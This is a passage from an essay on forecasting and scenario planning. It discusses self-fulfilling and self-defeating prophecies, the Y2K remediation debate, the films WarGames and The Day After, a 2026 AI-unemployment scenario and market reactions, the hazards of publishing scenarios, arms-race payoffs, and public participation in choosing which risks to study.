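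A few checks would catch the errors described earlier. A scenario cannot be more probable than any event it includes. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. If dividing an outcome into more branches raises its total probability, the forecasters should be able to name the new fact that justifies the increase. They should also make their first estimates privately and average them. Collins reports that the average forecast of Tetlock's foxes was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes, and that the average forecast of the hedgehogs was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because many of the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes cancelled out.

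The scenarios' signposts can become forecasting questions too. The forecasters might estimate the chance that the operator's engineers will ask to skip the delay before updating the backup in the next three months, or that another supermarket chain will cancel its practice day by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues showed that people can forecast with some skill over periods like these. If the forecasters score badly, the ministry should give less weight to their five-year estimate. Good scores are less conclusive, because people who predict the next three months well may not do so for the next thirty years.

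The experiments described here support the separate parts of this procedure, particularly starting from comparable cases and averaging several people's estimates, but none of them tested it as a whole.

For civilisational risk, the last steps have no comparable cases, but the forecasters can give a range for them. Suppose they agree that a certain catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening this century, but their estimates of the chance that survivors would never recover run from 1% to 30%. The risk of permanent loss through this catastrophe is then between 0.02% and 0.6%. This range comes entirely from the estimates about recovery, so research on how survivors could grow food and keep essential skills might narrow it, but another scenario about how the catastrophe begins would not.

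## When a scenario changes the society it describes

If the ministry in the invented country publishes its 2.5% estimate of a food shortage, along with the "Locked doors" scenario, people may respond by keeping cash at home, which would make the estimate too high. But if everyone tried to withdraw cash on the same afternoon, the estimate could be too low.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

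In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) observed that predicting a bank's failure can make the bank fail, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In his example, a sound bank collapses in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true.

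Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 million. It has 20 million in cash, and its loans will eventually bring in 90 million, so it can repay everyone. But if it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only two-thirds of their value. If depositors withdraw 40 million, the bank uses all its cash and sells 30 million of loans to raise the other 20 million. That leaves 60 million of loans, just enough to cover the remaining 60 million of deposits. If depositors withdraw any more, the last people in the queue will lose money. A depositor who expects a large run is therefore right to join it, even if they know the rumour is false.

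When a rumour causes a bank to fail, whoever started it can point to the failure as proof. Merton doubted that telling people the truth would break this circle, and preferred to change the institution. In the United States, an average of 2,276 banks a year suspended business in the years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance gave depositors much less reason to run, but it doesn't explain the whole drop, because many of the weakest banks had already failed.

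Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Such a prophecy changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. "Locked doors" would be one if people built up their cash over six months and the next outage did little harm. The ministry can make this more likely by filling the cash machines before it publishes the scenario.

A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm, because in both cases nothing goes wrong. As with the ministry's flagged designs, the best evidence of whether the warning was correct is what happened to people who ignored it.

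### The year 2000 problem

Many early programmers stored years as two digits, so their software could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that this fault, known as Y2K, could disrupt payrolls, banks and perhaps electricity supplies. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from about $200 billion to $500 billion. There were almost no serious failures on 1 January 2000.

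The Y2K fault was real. One American state reportedly left three computers unrepaired, and they shut down when the year changed. A US Senate committee set up to deal with the problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort had been justified, but the economist Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on it was wasted.

Italy provides some of Quiggin's best evidence. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that September the Senate committee was still worried about breakdowns there, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Yet Italy had no serious disruption, and Quiggin thinks it absurd to attribute this to Italians having few computers.

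But Italy was better prepared than it looked, as Y2K managers learned when they compared notes later that January. Umpleby reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that multinational companies had apparently been working with Italian utilities and important businesses without telling the government. When the national coordinator began checking the utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem.

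Countries that started late also had less to do. Engineers had feared that 2–3% of the chips built into equipment would fail, but by the end of 1999 their tests suggested that only 0.001% would. Those who had started early published lists of vulnerable devices, so others did not have to test everything. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that the cost of repairing a line of business software fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents.

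Comparing Italy with the United States therefore suggests only that a country lost little by starting after others had found the faults and written the repair tools. It cannot show what would have happened if nobody had prepared. Quiggin asks why Australia did not do as Italy did. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but waiting would have failed if every country had done it.

American small businesses offer a better comparison, because many of them made no repairs. In 1998 a survey by their trade federation found that up to 82% might have a problem but only half had acted or had a plan. The federation's worst case was 330,000 business failures (Los Angeles Times, *Don't Wait for Y2K to Get You*). In the last week of 1999, John Koskinen, who led the American effort, still warned that some firms could close if they waited for systems to fail before fixing them (The Christian Science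 Monitor, *The challenge of Y2K*).

On the first business day of 2000, a government help centre for small businesses received about 40 calls, roughly as many as on the days before. According to *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*, firms reported problems such as corrupted spreadsheets, but none that stopped them from shipping goods or paying staff.

These firms still had service from power companies, telephone companies and banks that had checked and repaired their own systems. The firms' experience supports waiting to fix minor systems until they fail, but not doing the same with a power station. Quiggin makes a similar exception for critical systems that have to run continuously.

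Both comparisons miss some failures, because few organisations wanted to admit them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Someone working in finance told Scientific American, in *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, that minor faults kept appearing but the public would almost certainly never hear of them, partly because firms feared lawsuits. Organisations could hide thousands of small faults in this way, but not a citywide power cut.

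Officials could also have used the record of 1999 as a signpost. Consultants at the Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, because many accounting systems enter a new year early. Quiggin notes that no critical system failures were reported in 1999. If ten critical failures had been coming, each with a 35% chance of occurring that year, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1%. With only two coming, it would have been 42%. The lack of reported failures was therefore good evidence against a general collapse, but weak evidence against one or two serious failures, or against many that would all occur at midnight.

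Managers had little reason to act on this evidence. Anyone who advised waiting would be blamed for a failure, while anyone who advised full repair could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing the sceptical case, and properly evaluating such programmes afterwards. The published verdicts come mostly from interested parties, including the Senate committee, which had pressed organisations to prepare, and Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999.

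The early warnings probably helped prevent real failures in important systems, and much of the later spending on minor systems was probably unnecessary. The warnings could also have been self-fulfilling if they had caused bank runs. At least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, but there was no general panic. The US Federal Reserve had stocked extra banknotes, a remedy much like Merton's.

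### Two films and a president

On 10 October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the area around Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw the broadcast that November. Four years later Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, and admirers of the film often give it some of the credit.

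The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt, but not that the film changed his policy. In the same entry, he concluded that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He already believed both, and had proposed a defence against missiles in March. Military officials also briefed him that autumn on the country's war plans. The treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who did not come to power until 1985. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in the public's views.

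The effect of *WarGames* is easier to trace. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it in June 1983 and, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, asked his most senior general a few days later whether such a thing could happen. The general looked into it and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

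The question, the investigation and the directive came in sequence, and the same president was involved in all three. But the film probably brought forward work that some officials already wanted to do. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre in 1981, and in the summer of 1983 a group of young people from Milwaukee made the news by breaking into real computers, including one at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The film's writers had also consulted Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had warned about such break-ins in the 1960s.

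*WarGames* pointed to a weakness that a general could check, but it didn't show the right way to fix it. The directive gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers. Many in Congress objected, and in 1987 Congress passed a law giving a civilian agency the main responsibility for the government's unclassified civilian systems.

### A scenario that may have moved the markets

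On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%, according to a summary by Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at *Fortune*.

The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. The market columnist DePorre (2026) called the scenario the main reason, although he noted that its writers had clearly said it was not a prediction. Investors may have ignored that statement, or accepted it and still thought the danger greater than before.

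The fall had other possible causes. A second columnist, at TheStreet Pro, wrote that the financial media spent most of that Monday blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, though the columnist thought fears about AI had done more damage. Investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt before Citrini published. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) describes a fall of 1.6% in the S&P 500 on 12 February. The timing supports little more than the suggestion in Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that a work of fiction may have "partly caused" the later fall.

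Researchers could test this by comparing companies named in the scenario with similar companies that it left out. News about tariffs should affect both groups about equally, so a much larger fall among the named companies would suggest that the scenario mattered.

Even then, the scenario would not be self-fulfilling. In Merton's example, withdrawals ruin the bank, but selling a software company's shares does not directly put accountants out of work. It might do so indirectly, if the company could no longer raise money and replaced its staff with cheaper machines. Falling prices also do not show how many people believed the scenario, since an investor who thinks it absurd may sell because they expect others to. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the scenario within days.

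### Hazards of publishing

A published scenario may give ideas to people who want to cause harm. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of Egyptian Islamic Jihad and later of al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had learned of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning can inform an attacker, although al-Qaeda never managed to build an effective biological weapon.

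Secrecy also causes problems, as British local planners found when they could not read the report on the Cygnus pandemic exercise. Writers can often avoid choosing between secrecy and publication by describing the consequences of an attack but not the method. Planners in Dark Winter, for example, could learn that hospitals lacked beds without learning how to grow smallpox. In the invented country, the ministry could announce that there are too few cash vans but withhold the command that closes 40,000 accounts until the operator has changed it. If readers could work out the weakness from the consequences, the ministry may have to repair it before publishing.

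Stories about a race can also encourage one. Merton gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms in response to the other, and the expectation helps bring about the war. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of long-range missiles, but the warnings had helped build support for a large expansion of the American missile force.

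Whether such a story matters depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two countries are developing a dangerous technology, and each can be careful or race. The table shows the value of each outcome to one country, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 8 | 4 |

Being careful is the better choice for a government if the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A scenario that lowers each government's estimate of that likelihood from 80% to 60% would make both race, and each would then see the other's racing as proof that the scenario was right.

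But if racing against a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 8, both countries would race regardless of what they had read. Suppressing the story would not stop them, and the governments would need to change the values in the table, for example through inspections with penalties for racing. A scenario can help with that if it shows how an agreement might work. AI 2027, for instance, has a second ending in which the leading company slows down. Readers can't tell from either ending which table matches their own situation, so writers should say what they assume each side would gain by going first.

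The third hazard is that people will mistake an exercise for a plot. On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise in which a new coronavirus killed 65 million people. The first known cases of Covid-19 occurred about two months later, and conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had known about the pandemic or planned it. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre had to explain that the exercise was not a prediction.

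The timing of the exercise, so soon before the outbreak, is less remarkable than it seems. If well-publicised pandemic exercises take place at random, twice a year on average, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fall in the three months before any given outbreak. A coronavirus was also an unsurprising choice for the exercise, because SARS and MERS had already shown how dangerous these viruses could be.

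These arguments will not persuade everyone, and false beliefs about the origin of a disease can make people less willing to cooperate with doctors. Cancelling exercises would still be a poor remedy, since officials would then find the gaps in their plans during a real outbreak. Secret exercises would look worse if somebody leaked them. Organisers can at least publish beforehand the purpose, the funders and the reasons for choosing the scenario, so that they don't seem to be inventing an explanation later. The UK government set Exercise Pegasus's outbreak on a fictional island, which may also have helped because nobody could accuse a real country of being the source.

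### Expecting a threshold

A technological singularity usually means a point at which AI begins to advance so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička, who criticised scenarios of gradual decline for leaving out resistance, argues that social upheaval could come before that point, because people who expect the singularity may organise, vote, invest or fight as if it were close. Jedlička calls this break in the life of a society a "social singularity".

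In Jedlička's account, the response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays do not qualify. It might stop the technology from reaching the threshold, in which case the idea of a singularity would have prevented one, like Merton's suicidal prophecy. Governments and companies might also ignore the warnings and reach the threshold.

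The idea usefully separates a predicted event from people's response to the prediction, which many forecasters treat as a single event. A country could ban a line of research because people feared a breakthrough that was in fact decades away, and the ban would restrict research just as much as if the breakthrough had been near. Merton's depositors likewise lost their money because people acted on a false belief that the bank was insolvent.

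It is harder to tell whether a social singularity has happened. Workers who strike because a machine has already taken their colleagues' jobs are reacting to its effects, not to a threshold they expect. When share prices fell after Citrini's scenario, investors may have been reacting to an expectation, but selling shares for a day does not redirect a technology. To test whether a social singularity has happened, researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as redirection, such as a law that halts a type of research, then show that the people behind it were responding to something that had not yet happened.

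Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict the timing. Revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, partly because one person's hesitation can change the outcome, as it did among the ten shops. The idea is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, but planners could use it to write scenarios in which fear of a technology, rather than the technology itself, closes a laboratory or brings down a government.

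### Who chooses the failures

If scenarios can influence laws and perhaps markets, the people who choose which failures to imagine have some power over everyone else. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk relied too heavily on the "techno-utopian approach". Its supporters hope for a vast, technologically advanced future and count its loss as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp objected that only a small, unrepresentative group holds this view, although the risks concern everyone.

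They wanted researchers to use a wider range of values and methods, and the public to have more say over the resulting policies. They also worried that people who think humanity's future is at stake may accept dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance. A broader group would be more likely to ask who could abuse that surveillance.

Their argument is strongest where a choice depends on values. Experts can estimate how likely machines are to take over most decisions, but they have no special authority to declare that a comfortable life in which people no longer make those decisions is a catastrophe. Involving more people also has a practical benefit, because planners can overlook those most exposed to a failure, as they did in the British pandemic exercises.

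One argument for leaving the choice to experts is that most citizens have never heard of many of the ways a grid or a laboratory can fail, and may choose the dangers they have seen in films. Members of the public also forecast less accurately than experts in the existential-risk tournament. Another argument is that some rehearsals depend on secret information. A ministry cannot tell a hundred strangers about an unrepaired fault in the payment network and expect all of them to keep quiet.

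Both arguments can be right if they apply to different decisions. Citizens could decide which losses matter most, such as a week without wages or a month without a court, and engineers could then work out what might cause them. Where details must stay secret, parliament could appoint a few members to attend the rehearsal and confirm that officials had tested what the citizens asked for. Nobody has shown that this arrangement would produce better plans, and a badly run assembly might merely approve a list officials had already written.

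Choosing citizens by lottery can miss small groups. If one adult in a hundred has lapsed identity papers, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody in that position. To make sure some were included, the ministry would have to invite them deliberately, as it invited the charity worker to the premortem. It could also publish the failures it decided not to rehearse, and its reasons, so that people outside the room could object while there was still time.
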